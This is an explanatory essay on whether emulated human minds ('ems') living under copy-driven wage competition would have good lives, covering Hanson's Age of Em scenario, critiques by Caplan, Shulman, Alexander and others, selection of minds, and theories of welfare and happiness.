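# Whether lives adapted to scarcity and competition are good lives for emulated minds

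## Why might emulated minds live in scarcity and competition?

Whole brain emulation is the proposal to run a human mind as software, by modeling a particular brain on a computer in enough detail that the model behaves as that brain would. Nobody has done this for a human being, and nobody is close. Economists and philosophers discuss it anyway because anyone with access to the file and a spare computer could copy such a mind, which has not been true of anyone who has lived so far and would matter a great deal to an economy.

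Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, calls an emulated human mind an "em". He has argued since the 1990s that cheap copying would push the wages of ems down to roughly what it costs to run them. He also expects most ems to be glad to exist. Other writers accept much of his economic argument but think such competition would produce minds that are miserable, content for the wrong reasons, or without much of what makes a life good.

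### Scanning, modelling and running a brain

To make an em, technicians would have to scan a brain in enough detail to record its cells, their connections and whatever features of a connection affect the signals that cross it. Present methods destroy the brain, because laboratories fix it chemically, cut it into slices some tens of nanometres thick and photograph each slice under an electron microscope. Researchers would also need a model of each kind of component that gives its next state from its present state and inputs. A computer would then run all the components together, with artificial senses and a real or virtual body attached. In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) compares this procedure to porting software. A programmer who knows the language can move a program to a new machine without understanding what the program does. Similarly, engineers might run a brain long before anyone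 could explain human thought or write an equally capable program from scratch.

An emulation has to reproduce the causes of behaviour as well as the behaviour. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with a language model trained on someone's diary. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary omits, the model would probably make one up, whereas an emulation of the diarist would retrieve the memory or report that it was missing.

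Complete wiring maps exist so far only for small animals such as the nematode worm and the fruit fly. The largest piece of human brain imaged at the resolution of single synapses is about one cubic millimetre, or 0.00007% of the whole, according to Zanichelli and colleagues. In *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026) ran one fly's wiring as a network of 172,433 neurons inside a simulated body, with no training. The simulated fly reached 95% of the odour sources, but only 18% when they shuffled which neurons connect to which. A wiring map still omits the exact strength and delay of each synapse and the electrical properties of each neuron, as the neuroscience writer Mineault (2026) points out in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, and he says that nobody has uploaded a fly. Zanichelli's co-author Maximilian Schons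 finds it plausible, in Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, that a human brain will run on a computer within the next few decades.

It is unclear whether an em would feel anything. Hanson observed in 1994 that an em must at least act as if it had feelings, so many people would believe it had them. An em with no inner life would probably have no welfare, so the debate over em lives assumes that ems have inner lives.

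### Copies, speeds and bodies

Copying is the main reason emulated minds might live in scarcity and competition. If engineers can copy the state of an em's brain to new hardware while the original keeps running, the two minds will be identical at first and then diverge as their experiences differ. The copy has the original's memories and skills, so it can start work immediately. All the copies descended from one scanned person can be called a line, and a successful line could include millions of copies.

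Ems can also run at different speeds. In *The Age of Em* (Hanson 2016), the book that grew out of the early article, an em's hardware cost rises roughly in proportion to its speed, over a range that extends at least a million times above and below the human rate. The typical em runs a thousand times faster than a human brain, so it experiences a year (a "subjective year") in under nine hours. Because cost and speed rise together, a subjective year costs about the same whether the em runs fast or slowly. Calculations of em incomes are easiest to follow in subjective years.

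Ems also have few bodily needs. They do not eat or catch diseases, but they do need hardware, electricity and cooling. Hanson thought they would also need some connection to a physical or virtual world, because an em without any senses or limbs would probably go mad or try to kill itself. He imagined physical bodies about seven millimetres tall, small enough to keep up with a brain running 260 times faster than usual, but acknowledged that many ems would prefer to live in virtual surroundings.

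### How copying drives down wages

For an em, subsistence is an income that just covers the hardware, energy and upkeep needed to keep it running. Economists call a population Malthusian, after the English population theorist Thomas Malthus, when it grows until income per person falls to about subsistence. People in rich countries have escaped this condition for about two centuries because wealth has grown faster than population. Raising a human worker takes about twenty years, but copying an em avoids this delay, which removes the main reason high wages can last.

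In 1994, Hanson imagined an em who works as a contract lawyer and does not care either way whether the world contains more people like her. Someone offers to pay for a copy of her, which will have her training but not her property, job or husband. She agrees if she thinks the copy would find its life worth living, by which Hanson means better to have existed than not. She thinks it would, as long as it can earn enough for some minimum standard of living. When lawyers earn well above that minimum, the copy can even borrow the price of its own hardware, repay the lender from its wages and still judge the bargain a good one. There is therefore some lowest wage at which she will agree to be copied.

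Wages would fall nearly as far even if most ems refused such offers. As long as a few accept and cannot agree among themselves to hold back, they keep making copies while the wage exceeds the lowest they will take, and each new copy lowers it. The wage stops falling near the lowest pay that any competent em lawyer will accept. By then there are more lawyers than before, a large share of them copies of one woman, but many who held out for higher pay have lost their work. Wages fall more slowly in trades where no em has experience, because copies must first be trained, but an investor can lend a copy the cost of its training too.

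Hanson sees two points at which wages could stop falling. The first is where no capable em thinks another copy is worth making at the going wage. If people's values stayed as they are, wages would reach that point early, because few of the people who would make productive ems would now work for bare subsistence. But Hanson expects competition to remove this limit, because the ems who accept the lowest wages would multiply most. The second point is subsistence, where any further cut in an em's standard of living would damage its work so badly that it could no longer pay for even the reduced standard.

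Suppose an em costs $1,000 to run for a subjective year and its work at first earns $50,000. The first copy then produces a surplus of $49,000 a year, which it and its lender can divide, and this attracts more lenders. Suppose also that the wage in this trade halves whenever the number of workers doubles. After five doublings, there are 32 workers for each original one and the wage is about $1,560, so copying is still profitable. A sixth doubling would lower the wage to about $780, less than an em costs to run, so copying stops before then, at about fifty workers for each original one and a wage of just over $1,000.

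If demand for the work responds more strongly to a lower price, so that the wage halves only when the number of workers quadruples, the wage still falls to the same level. But the trade now employs 2,500 times as many workers as at the start, and their combined pay is fifty times what it was. Hanson can therefore predict both falling wages and rising total wealth, and he thinks people who own shares in the hardware and the loans could grow richer while their own labour lost its value.

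No human trade adjusts like this. Hanson mentions the Hutterites, an American religious group whose families averaged nine children for a century. Even at that rate, a fiftyfold increase would take between two and three generations, and the economy would have changed radically by then.

The example starts from a point that technology is not close to reaching, where an em costs far less to run than it can earn. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* by Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), a shorter web version of their report, estimates that a human-scale simulation would need one to three petabytes of memory. A leading graphics processor held 288 gigabytes in 2025, so one mind would need at least 3,400 processors. Until the cost comes down, an em is a scientific curiosity that has no effect on wages.

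### How close to subsistence?

By 2016, Hanson expected almost all wages to lie within roughly a factor of four of the cost of renting an emulated mind's hardware and utilities, once a thousand scanned people compete for jobs and engineers have a thousand useful small modifications to choose from. If that cost were $1,000, for example, a wage of up to about $4,000 would fit his estimate.

The range is wide, and Peter McCluskey complained about it in his *Book review* of *The Age of Em*. He asked whether wages would settle 50% above subsistence or 1% above it, suspected that Hanson meant something nearer 50%, and thought the difference mattered. The first commenter under the review guesses, without giving a derivation, that 10% is typical, with variation between individuals. The commenter also concedes that "I should have been clearer", which only the book's author would have reason to write,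 so the guess is almost certainly Hanson's own.

In the example, an em with an income 10% above subsistence has $100 a year to spend as it likes, enough for about five more weeks of running time. With an income of four times its hardware cost, it would have $3,000, enough for three more years. The two figures may not conflict, because they seem to use different baselines. Hanson's 1994 description of subsistence already includes whatever rest and comfort an em needs to work well, which could cost much more than the hardware alone.

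### An em's day

Hanson expects ems to work most of the time, perhaps twelve hours of each subjective day. Most work in virtual offices, which have to be plain enough not to distract them. In his scenario, they spend their leisure in comfortable, beautiful virtual places, in spectacularly good-looking virtual bodies, and never have to suffer hunger, exhaustion, sickness, dirt or physical pain. They also don't need to fear sudden death, because an em can afford to save a spare copy of itself every few minutes. They seldom have reason to look at the machinery that supports all this, which sits in dense, hot cities where cooling pipes fill about half the space.

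Comfort is cheap in this world because scenery takes little computing compared with a mind. Company is expensive, and Hanson notes that it would usually cost too much to fill a virtual world with intelligent characters who are there only to entertain, since each would need about as much hardware as an em. Free time is expensive too, because an em's hardware still has to be paid for during hours when it earns no wage. Ems are therefore poor mainly in free time. McCluskey suggests that ems could equally be called rich people with high living expenses, and he doubts that any objective unit of value would show which description was right. The description hardly matters to how well their lives go, since an em with a palace but no time to enjoy it still lacks something.

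Hanson thinks that after a few subjective centuries, a mind becomes too inflexible to compete with younger ones and has to retire, though retirement at a very slow speed costs almost nothing. Many working ems never reach that point because they are short-lived copies, made for one task and then ended or retired. An em that cannot pay its way may also lose its hardware. Hanson's 1994 article describes copies that run out of money and face eviction from their own brains.

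Ems can also count on a life without pain only while somebody protects them. Torturing a mind in software leaves no marks, and Hanson warned that a thief who stole one copy could run millions more as tormented slaves. He later argued that low wages would remove most of the profit from owning slaves. The example partly supports this, since a free em earns $1,100 and costs $1,000, so an owner who pays it nothing gains only $100 a year. But low profits would not deter owners who want something other than money.

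### Ways the argument could fail

The argument depends on free copying, competitive labour markets and the absence of any authority strong enough to stop either. Hanson usually assumes that markets are competitive and lightly regulated, and he says he chose his assumptions either because they seemed most likely or because they were simple enough to reason from. The argument also requires ems to arrive while other kinds of artificial intelligence are still, in his words, "less than halfway to human level abilities", so that human-like minds have jobs to compete for.

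In *Non-Malthusian Scenarios*, Wei Dai, a contributor to the forum LessWrong, collected six ways the future might avoid general poverty. He was responding to blog posts in which Hanson forecast near-subsistence living for our descendants in general, so the list is not specifically about ems. Some of its entries look stronger or weaker if minds can be copied.

A world government could keep em wages from falling by limiting the population. Hanson agrees that strong global coordination could do this, but he doubts that a limit could be enforced. A ban needs close surveillance everywhere, because a single hidden data centre can hold a large population, and in 1994 he predicted that a ban short of worldwide would only move the first ems to another country. Wei Dai suggests that even without a world government, strong defences might let individual nations or communities restrict their own numbers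 and keep others out. Hanson replies in the first comment under Dai's post (plainly his, since it defends the forecasts as "my claims") that such places might stay rich while the median person in the world did not. His point is especially strong for ems, because if nine countries in ten restrict copying and the tenth allows it, almost all ems will soon live in the tenth.

Competition in the labour market could also be weaker than the argument requires. Members of one line of copies trust each other more than most colleagues do, and Hanson raised the possibility in the original article that they might agree to limit their numbers to keep their wages up. Such an agreement protects a line only while its rivals cannot do the job nearly as well for less, so it probably would not last with a thousand lines competing.

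Wei Dai suggests that a nation needs the right mixture of people and machines. In his view, nations that spend too much on people fall behind their rivals, so the survivors limit their populations and have more wealth per head. Hanson replied that Dai should learn more growth theory, but did not explain why when asked. The 1994 article contains a reason. As em labour becomes cheaper, employers use more of it and fewer machines, so the best mixture shifts towards people.

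That answer fails if machines do the work better at any wage. Another commenter on Wei Dai's post recalls the researcher Carl Shulman's suggestion that specialised AI systems which nobody would consider sentient might end up doing most jobs. This now looks like the most likely way for the scenario to fail. If human emulation is decades away, as Schons estimates, the scenario requires AI to stay well short of human ability for decades, and few people following the field in 2026 would count on that. Ems might still exist in such a world, but employers would have no reason to copy them by the million, and a contract lawyer's wage would not set their standard of living.

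Some of the other entries on the list matter less where minds can copy themselves. Wei Dai proposes that ideas and fashions might lead people to put their efforts into spreading the ideas instead of having children, which may already be happening among humans. But an em's copy inherits its attitudes exactly, so Hanson thought that ideas from outside a line of copies would interfere less, and that a fashion for not copying would have to spread to every line at once, because any line that resisted it would soon outnumber the rest.

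Unlimited economic growth would not be enough by itself to keep incomes up either. Wealth would have to grow faster than ems can multiply, and Hanson expects an em economy to double every few weeks because factories can make workers as fast as any other kind of capital. Wei Dai also lists war, disease and natural disaster, but these keep incomes up by killing people, a drawback one of his readers pointed out. If ems had backups, their population would also recover as soon as someone replaced the hardware.

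### The evidence from history

Hanson supports the forecast by claiming that most humans before the industrial era, and almost all animals, lived near subsistence. Historians dispute how well the Malthusian model fits pre-industrial societies, including how close populations were to the limit their resources could support and how quickly they returned to it after a plague or a run of good harvests. Readers of *Non-Malthusian Scenarios* argue over the same points. One sees little evidence that most past societies were near their limit. Another answers that income per head barely grew in a million years, as the model predicts. A third says that Tuscany did not regain its 1350 peak until 1850.

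Flat income over a very long period shows that population kept up with production, but not that people had barely enough to live on. Income can stay flat at a level well above hunger if custom, late marriage or insecurity holds births down. Tuscany's five centuries count against the view that human populations recover quickly, but much less against Hanson's forecast about ems, who could make up the same loss in weeks. The dispute over the income level applies more readily to ems, because they might have customs too, and no historical measurement supports the guess of 10% above subsistence.

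### Welfare and a life worth living

Philosophers use "welfare" to mean how well a life goes for the one who lives it, as distinct from how useful the life is to an employer or how much good it does others. A life is worth living if its goods outweigh its bads for the one who lives it. Hanson's lawyer applies roughly this test when she decides whether to make a copy, but she is predicting another mind's future, and she does so while someone is offering to pay.

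Philosophers have long disagreed about what counts as a good or a bad in this sum. According to hedonism, a life goes well to the extent that it contains more pleasure than suffering. According to desire theories, it goes well to the extent that the person gets what she wants. According to objective list theories, things such as knowledge, friendship, achievement and freedom make a life better whether or not the person wants or enjoys them.

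Hedonism, desire theories and objective list theories often agree about human lives, because people tend to want friends and enjoy having them. The theories could disagree about ems. An em who enjoys its twelve-hour days, wants no other existence and has no time for anyone outside its work is doing well according to hedonism and desire theories, but may be doing badly according to an objective list that includes friendship.

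## Which minds would competition select, and would they fit their conditions?

Cheap copying would make ems numerous and badly paid, but a world of ambitious surgeons could have the same wages as one of meek clerks. What ems are like depends on selection, which could work in three ways: people choose whose brains to scan, engineers adjust the resulting minds, and some lines then multiply faster than others. The last is closest to natural selection, but the choice of whom to scan comes earlier and may matter more.

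### Choosing whom to scan

Developers choose their first subjects before any em exists, so their choice shapes the em population from the start. Hanson expects low wages once about a thousand scanned people are competing for jobs. If developers could pick those thousand from the world's eight billion people, they could be extremely selective, taking one person in eight million.

Developers who searched for a single quality could therefore find extraordinary people, but those who searched for several at once would have to settle for less of each. Suppose that a good em needs ten qualities, which are equally important and independent. Only about 800 people in eight billion would be in the top fifth for all ten, so developers with a thousand places to fill would have to include some who fell short. Developers would do better than this in practice, because real qualities tend to occur together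 and some matter more than others. Still, an employer who insists on extreme obedience, for example, will usually have to accept a little less talent.

Developers can choose again later. Hanson expects them to scan people at the peak of their careers first, and later young people who are better able to learn. But a newcomer would face established lines that know each other well and, he thinks, discriminate against lines with few members. The first choice could therefore have a lasting effect.

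### Adjusting minds

Hanson assumes that nobody in the em era understands brains well enough to reorganise them, so engineers have only a limited set of "tweaks", small changes that happen to help. He expects these to weaken some inclinations, such as those toward art, sex or parenting. But he thinks ems are unlikely to lose any large human capacity altogether, because the brain's complexity limits what anyone can change.

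Engineers could find tweaks quickly, using a method that Carl Shulman describes in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010). An experimenter makes many copies of one em and alters each in a way that imitates a drug, an operation or a genetic change. The experimenter then tests how well the altered copies work, copies the best and deletes the rest. Shulman expects most alterations to leave the em impaired or mentally ill, and a few to make it more productive. Experimenters would improve training the same way, by teaching each of thousands or millions of copies differently. At a thousand times human speed, a trial that lasts a year for the em takes nine hours, so a successful tweak could spread through a line of copies within days.

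In another *Book review* of *The Age of Em*, the blogger Scott Alexander thinks tweaks would go further than Hanson expects. A high enough dose of the antidepressant Paxil already suppresses sexual desire, so he expects ems to have an equivalent almost immediately. Employers could also give ems the effects of a stimulant, confined to the parts of the brain where it helps, and raise the dose whenever an em's attention drifted. He worries most that employers might control the brain's reward system directly, which could produce workers who never want to think about anything but their current task.

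Paxil is good evidence that engineers could find crude changes early, but weaker evidence that they could find precise ones, since doctors don't prescribe the drug for this effect and would mostly prefer to avoid the effect. If most changes do damage, as Shulman expects, the useful ones will also be hard to combine. But competition would push lines to adopt risky changes. Shulman points out that if a change raises both productivity and the chance of insanity, a line that declines it may fall behind one that accepts it.

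### Lines that multiply faster

Suppose that line A doubles every month and line B every two months. A starts with one em and B with a million.

| Months | Line A | Line B | A's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 million | 0.0001% |
| 20 | 1 million | 1 billion | 0.1% |
| 40 | 1.1 trillion | 1.05 trillion | 51% |
| 60 | 1.15 quintillion | 1.07 quadrillion | 99.9% |

The ratio of A to B doubles every two months. Starting from one in a million, it has to double about twenty times before the lines are equal in size, which takes 40 months. In general, the time needed is the number of doublings by which one line is behind, divided by the extra doublings it makes each month (here, 20 divided by ½). After two years, A would still be less than half of one percent of the population, and an observer might reasonably ignore it, but less than three years later it would be almost the whole population.

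A line with a smaller advantage takes proportionately longer to overtake its rival. If B doubles every month and A makes 1.1 doublings in the same time, A needs about 200 months, or nearly 17 years, to overtake B. Hanson expects the whole em era to last only a year or two by human clocks, so an advantage of this size would have little effect before the era ended. Faster growth would shorten the wait, since a line that doubled every week would overtake one that doubled every two weeks in 40 weeks instead of 40 months. But if lines differ only in how fast they grow, the original choice of whom to scan will probably shape the em era more than the lines' later growth does.

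The table also assumes that both lines have room to grow, which they might not have in a market near subsistence. Shulman argues that even a modest advantage in productivity would then let one line outbid the rest for hardware. Suppose again that an em costs $1,000 to run for a subjective year, and that A does 5% more work than B in that time. A's owners or lenders keep making copies until each A earns only $1,000. At the same rate of pay, each B earns about $952 and cannot cover its costs. Even if Bs were almost the entire population at first, they would lose their hardware as their leases ran out.

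Willingness to work for less has the same effect as productivity. If one em insists on a life that costs $1,100 a year and an equally able em accepts one that costs $1,000, both have work at a wage of $50,000, but only the second has work once the wage falls below $1,100. A preference worth $100, which hardly mattered when labour was scarce, then determines which of them exists in large numbers. As with the contract lawyers, a few willing people are enough to produce this effect.

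This process would not lead to a single line taking every job. Different lines could be better at different kinds of work, and some might own enough property to live on. Hanson expects the thousand most productive lines to earn most of the wages, which allows some variety.

### The traits Hanson expects

In *Are Workaholics Human*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson predicted that the first ems would come from very productive people who are willing to work very hard, and that they would rest little more than they needed to recover. In the book, he expects ems to be smart, gritty, mindful, conscientious, agreeable, extraverted and emotionally stable, and to tend to be married, religious and early risers. As a group, they would be about as exceptional as today's billionaires, heads of state and Olympic gold medallists. Most would have a subjective age of fifty or more, because he thinks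 productivity peaks around then. They would share the temperament of older people, who lie less, trust more and prefer peace to excitement.

The list is based on traits that correlate with productivity among people today, and some may not carry over to ems. Marriage might help people work because of what a spouse does for them, but an em copied for a job may leave its spouse behind, as the lawyer's copy did in Hanson's 1994 example. Early risers do well in offices that open early, but an employer can start an em at whatever hour suits the em, or spend the whole day running copies saved at its best hour. Intelligence and persistence seem much safer predictions, because it is hard to imagine a demanding job in which they would not help.

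Hanson has a stronger case that ems would be at ease with being copied, because it rests on costs. He estimates that using short-lived copies cuts costs by a factor of two or three, although the line loses whatever those copies might have learned from the task. An em that refused to make them would have to be two or three times as productive as its rivals to compete for such work. A thousand lines, all chosen for exceptional ability, are unlikely to differ by that much.

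Alexander observes that whether ending a copy is really a death hardly matters to this argument, because at least some ems will think it isn't and will volunteer. Reason's reviewer, in *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, doubts that copies would accept their end so calmly, since each would be a fully aware mind with its own identity. But the reviewer also notes that a copy with only enough computing time to do its task would have little chance to plan an escape. A line could therefore use short-lived copies successfully even if some changed their minds when the day ended.

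### Would employers copy the most obedient people?

Bryan Caplan, Hanson's fellow economist at George Mason University, thinks Hanson's ems have far too much personality. In a review on Econlib, he asked why employers would not copy the most "robot-like" people, humble workaholics with hardly any personal life who would serve without complaint. If employers did this, most of what Hanson infers about ems from the behaviour of ordinary people, including their love lives and religion, would be wrong.

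Caplan (2016) gives a fuller argument in a later post. He argues that most people feel little sympathy for things they don't regard as human, so he expects neither they nor their laws to protect ems. At first, humans will choose which brains to copy and the conditions the copies wake up in, and slavery will be one of the options. Caplan thinks that, morals and law aside, an employer's only selfish reason not to treat workers as slaves is that it can't tell how much they are capable of. Copying solves this problem because the employer can make a few dozen copies, give them life-or-death reasons to excel, and record what they achieve. It can then use threats of pain to hold every other copy to that standard.

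Caplan adds that this control would never end, because employers would have bred ems for docility like farm animals. In another post on Econlib (2016), he notes that slave owners sent rebellious slaves to "breakers" because a docile slave saved the owner the expense of torture and fear. Emulation would let an owner start with someone docile. Caplan isn't distressed by any of this, because he doubts that ems would be conscious.

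The argument combines docile ems with threats of pain, and the two are hard to reconcile. Employers would have much less use for threats if developers had found people who serve gladly, so a need for threats would mean that the ems are less docile than Caplan says. An employer might use threats once, to measure an em's ability, and rely on docility afterwards, but an em that did its best under threat might not do so without one.

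In a comment on the post, Peter McCluskey questions whether human owners could closely control ems that run much faster than they do. If an em runs a thousand times faster than a human, an owner who checks on it once a day is absent for about three of the em's years. McCluskey compares this to the longest sea voyages of past centuries, and doubts that slavery worked well under such conditions. He also thinks that a company under close human control would react too slowly to compete with one whose em managers had more discretion. An owner could use fast ems as overseers, but would have to trust their judgement.

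Caplan wrote this fuller case in reply to Hanson, after an earlier exchange. In an answer that Hanson added to his post *My Questions For Bryan*, Caplan had said that everything depends on which people get emulated, and that no standard academic theory settles this. Hanson then read the literature on the economics of slavery, and wrote in *Caplan Debate Status* that he still found no reason to expect ems so docile that they lacked human-like personalities.

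The number of people who could be scanned gives some support to Caplan's prediction that ems would be obedient. A developer could keep only the most obedient person in every thousand and still have eight million candidates for a thousand places. It could then choose the ablest one in 8,000, which leaves plenty of talent for most jobs. This gives much less support to his claim that ems would have little personality, because an obedient person can still fall in love or believe in God. His prediction also depends on who chooses. Owners would favour ems that obey, but ems that own themselves and keep their earnings would gain more from being able to bargain. Hanson expects successful ems to sell themselves harder and ask for what they want more directly, which makes sense only if they have some bargaining power.

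### Selection on whole lines

Shulman argues that competition could favour superorganisms, by which he means groups of related emulations whose members are ready to sacrifice themselves for the group's shared aims. A short-lived copy leaves no copies of its own, but selection could still favour traits that make it good at its job if its work helps related emulations to be copied. In the same way, a skin cell dies without passing on its genes but helps other cells of the body to pass on the same ones.

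Shulman first argues that a line gains advantages if its members don't object to deletion. People work much better when they are fresh than when they are tired, distracted or bored. Such a line can save its members' states regularly, find one at peak performance, and run a new copy from that state for every short task. He estimates that this could multiply output several times for any job that takes less than about an hour. The line can also run the large experiments described above, because it can delete the failures and reuse their hardware.

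Deletion also makes copies easier to trust. Copies start with the same loyalties, which a line can test thoroughly in staged situations. Experience might change a copy's values over time, but a copy that consents to be deleted after a short period is gone before that happens. Stable, shared values would also let a line keep an agreement to limit its numbers without a court to enforce it. The line could even accept terrible losses in a war. Shulman imagines a first strike that destroys the enemy but exposes the attacker to retaliation that kills 90% of its population. Self-concerned individuals would see this as a disaster, but a superorganism could replace the dead from saved copies.

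Members could accept deletion for different reasons. Some might follow the philosopher Derek Parfit, who held that what matters in survival is psychological connection, which another copy could supply. Shulman cites a 2009 survey in which more than a third of philosophy faculty accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives having their body destroyed and an identical one built elsewhere. Others might believe that deletion is death and accept it for the sake of the group, as a soldier might. Even an em that cared only about its own future copies would have a reason to make them care about each other, since it would want all of them to do well.

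If these advantages are as large as Shulman thinks, the outbidding argument implies that superorganisms would displace their rivals. A superorganism with several times the output of its rivals would do so in less than 40 months.

Hanson replied on his blog, in *Shulman On Superorgs*, that sharing values has greater drawbacks than Shulman supposes. Organisms and human organisations have always faced similar pressures, and they manage strong loyalty in a team much better than in a nation. Copies that do different jobs adapt to those jobs, and there may be no way to merge what they learn into one mind. A group of copies that keeps resetting its members to the same saved version therefore loses much of its ability to improve. Human minds have also been evolving to suit loyal teams for a very long time, so making them more loyal would probably weaken something else, such as mental agility.

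Hanson adds that property and contracts already provide most of the benefits. An em can agree to the terms of a copy's life before making the copy, including that the life ends when the copy can no longer pay for it. He expects some selection for people who accept such terms peacefully, but much less than it would take to produce devotion to a superorganism.

Hanson's reply works well against superorganisms the size of a civilisation but less well against small ones. He concedes that copies trained together for the same job would share values a little more easily, and in his own scenario short-lived copies do most of the work. Hanson and Shulman therefore both expect minds that tolerate deletion, though they disagree about how loyal those minds would be.

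The disagreement bears on whether ems would suit their conditions. If a line depends on its members' consent, a copy that dreads its end endangers the line, and selection will tend to remove such copies. If a contract and an off switch can secure compliance instead, the line can prosper even when its copies are unwilling, so strong enforcement would reduce the selection pressure for ems to be comfortable with how they live.

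### The Dream Time

Hanson also argues more generally that competition would bring minds back into line with their conditions. He makes this argument about distant descendants of any kind in "This is the Dream Time" (2009), an essay now in the online collection *Our Motives*, and applies the same idea to ems in *The Age of Em*. According to the essay, our hunting ancestors lived near subsistence and had many false beliefs, but their illusions rarely did them much harm and their behaviour was mostly adaptive. Hanson expects our distant descendants to be in a similar position, because no economy can outgrow a freely multiplying population forever. Even if income doubled only once a century, it would grow by a factor of about 10<sup>3000</sup> in a million years, and our galaxy has only about 10<sup>70</sup> atoms.

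Our era falls between these two long periods. Hanson calls it the dreamtime, after the Aboriginal Australian term for an age of creation. He says rich modern people act on wildly false beliefs and on values that don't help them multiply. Knowledge changes so quickly that almost anything seems possible, and wealth protects people from the consequences of their mistakes. People evolved to impress each other, often by deceiving themselves, and to try harder at this in good times. By ancestral standards, the whole modern era is a good time. Modern people also hear music and stories all day from specialists far better than any campfire performer. Hanson's evidence includes spending on medicine that doesn't improve health and, above all, that rich people have far fewer children than they can afford.

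False beliefs and non-adaptive values are different, though the essay treats them as parts of the same delusion. Someone who pays for a useless treatment has made a mistake by their own standards. A couple who stop at two children because they want time for other things may understand their situation well. Their preference will become rarer if others have larger families, but that doesn't make it a delusion. Competition might correct the wasteful medical spending and eliminate the couple's way of life, but only the first change is obviously a gain for the people concerned.

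Fifteen years later, Hanson wrote on Overcoming Bias that the question of delusions had distracted him, and that he hadn't thought enough about how hard and painful a return to adaptive behaviour might be. The first ems would have to make this return.

### Foraging minds among copies

Until about 10,000 years ago, humans normally lived in small groups that hunted and gathered. Ehrlich and Ehrlich (2022) call the change since then an evolutionary instant, and compare the last 300 of our species' 300,000 years to a dangerous fever. Three hundred years is about twelve generations, so a person scanned in the coming century would have a brain that evolved mostly for life in a small group, along with the habits and ideals of the dreamtime, and copying would reproduce all of this exactly.

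Some of an em's surroundings could suit such a mind quite well. Hanson puts foraging bands at 20 to 50 people, and expects many ems to work in teams that start together, socialise mainly with each other and end or retire together. Working in such a team is closer to life in a band than most city dwellers' work is. He also expects ems to avoid having two members of one line in the same social setting, because it complicates relationships. Virtual scenery is cheap, so an office can look like a forest if that helps people work. In these cases, employers adapt the conditions to the mind, which may be quicker than adapting the mind.

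An em that runs a thousand times faster than a human need not feel hurried if its colleagues run at the same speed, but the physical world would seem very slow to it. Alexander calculates that an hour's flight from New York to Los Angeles would last about forty days for such an em, so it would probably never make the trip. Friends who took jobs at different speeds would have trouble holding a conversation.

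The worst mismatch concerns death. Animals that feared death lived longer and left more offspring, and humans inherited the fear. A short-lived copy has no use for this fear, but it has the same brain as a human and knows when its day will end. Selection can favour people who regard a copy's ending as forgetting a day's work, but no human has ever been in quite that position, so it is uncertain whether they would still feel that way when their own turn came.

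Conditions could also change before selection had adapted ems to them. Hanson assumes that the em economy doubles every month, while ours takes about fifteen years. For an em running at human speed, the economy would change 180 times faster than ours does for us. But for an em running at a thousand times human speed, a month lasts 83 subjective years, so its surroundings would change more slowly than ours, and it might see only two or three doublings before its mind became too inflexible to compete. Caplan thinks regulation and scarce resources would keep growth far below Hanson's figure, which would make a fast em's life even more stable.

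However, selection between lines has to keep up with the whole economy, and running ems faster does not speed it up. In the example, A needs 40 months to draw level with B, which is more than 3,300 subjective years for a fast em, and the total population grows about two-million-fold in that time. A trait that gave A its advantage in a small, new economy would have to remain useful in a vastly larger one. Engineers could respond much sooner with tweaks and retraining, but only as far as they can change a mind without damaging it.

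Ems would probably behave in ways that suited their economy long before their minds were well suited to it. Something like this happened when foragers became farmers. According to Hanson, that change took strong cultural pressure. Farmers did what farming required, though their minds had evolved for a different life.

### Fitting one's conditions and faring well in them

A mind is adapted if its traits raise its fitness, meaning they help minds of its kind become a larger share of the population. Such traits may or may not be pleasant to have. Hunger, for example, is an adaptation that works because it hurts. Foragers who felt it strongly went to look for food, and left more descendants than those who didn't mind being hungry.

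The same could be true of ems. One line might work hard because it loves the work, and another equally hard because it is terrified of losing its hardware. If they cost the same to run and produce the same amount, they will spread at the same rate. Both fit their conditions equally well, though almost anyone would rather be a member of the first. But near subsistence, a 5% difference in output could be enough for one line to drive out the other, so which one survives may depend on whether minds work better when they enjoy the work or when they are afraid.

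## Would minds adapted to their conditions be happy?

Competition could favour ems that enjoy their work or ems that fear failure, depending partly on what purpose feelings serve. Biologists and economists have studied that purpose in animals, whose feelings natural selection has shaped.

### What pleasure and pain do

Some feelings teach us something and are no longer needed once we have learned it, like the pain that teaches a child not to touch a hot stove. Other feelings direct attention for as long as a condition lasts. Hunger has to return every day, however good an animal becomes at finding food. *Don't overupdate on evolutionary cost-balancing arguments*, an essay on the welfare of wild animals, points out that an animal that got used to hunger would stop foraging.

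The essay argues that lasting feelings are more often bad, like hunger, cold and anxiety, than good. There are many more ways for a body to be in a bad state than a good one, so an animal usually has something to correct. Prey animals may stay anxious even when no predator is near, because the anxiety keeps them watchful.

Ems would escape much of this, since they need never feel hungry or cold or face predators. But an em living near subsistence could still worry about its next contract or the lease on its hardware. As long as the threat was real, worry might keep the em working, in which case selection would not tend to remove it.

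### Happiness as a measuring instrument

In *Evolutionary Efficiency and Happiness* (first drafted in 2003, published in 2007), the economists Luis Rayo and Gary Becker treat happiness as a tool for comparing options. Their example is a forager who looks around for fruit, decides where to go, and ends the day more or less happy depending on how much she has collected. Her genes can't encode which tree to climb today, but they can influence how happy each possible harvest makes her. Rayo and Becker work out which link between harvest and happiness would lead her to collect the most fruit.

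Two limits complicate the problem. Happiness has a highest and a lowest value because a brain is finite. And the forager can't tell two options apart if the happiness she expects from them differs by less than some small amount.

Suppose a forager's happiness runs from 0 to 1 and she can't notice a difference smaller than 0.05. Harvests range from 0 to 100 pieces of fruit. If happiness rises evenly over the whole range, each piece adds 0.01. A tree that yields 52 pieces then makes her only 0.04 happier than a tree that yields 48, so she can't tell which is better. Now suppose her happiness stays at 0 up to 40 pieces, rises evenly to 1 at 60, and stays there. Each piece between 40 and 60 adds 0.05, so the better tree makes her 0.2 happier and she can easily pick it.

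But in a rich season, the same trees might yield 78 and 82 pieces. Both would make her as happy as she can be, so she again couldn't choose between them. She does best if the sensitive part of her happiness scale moves up in good seasons and down in bad ones, much as a pupil adjusts to the light.

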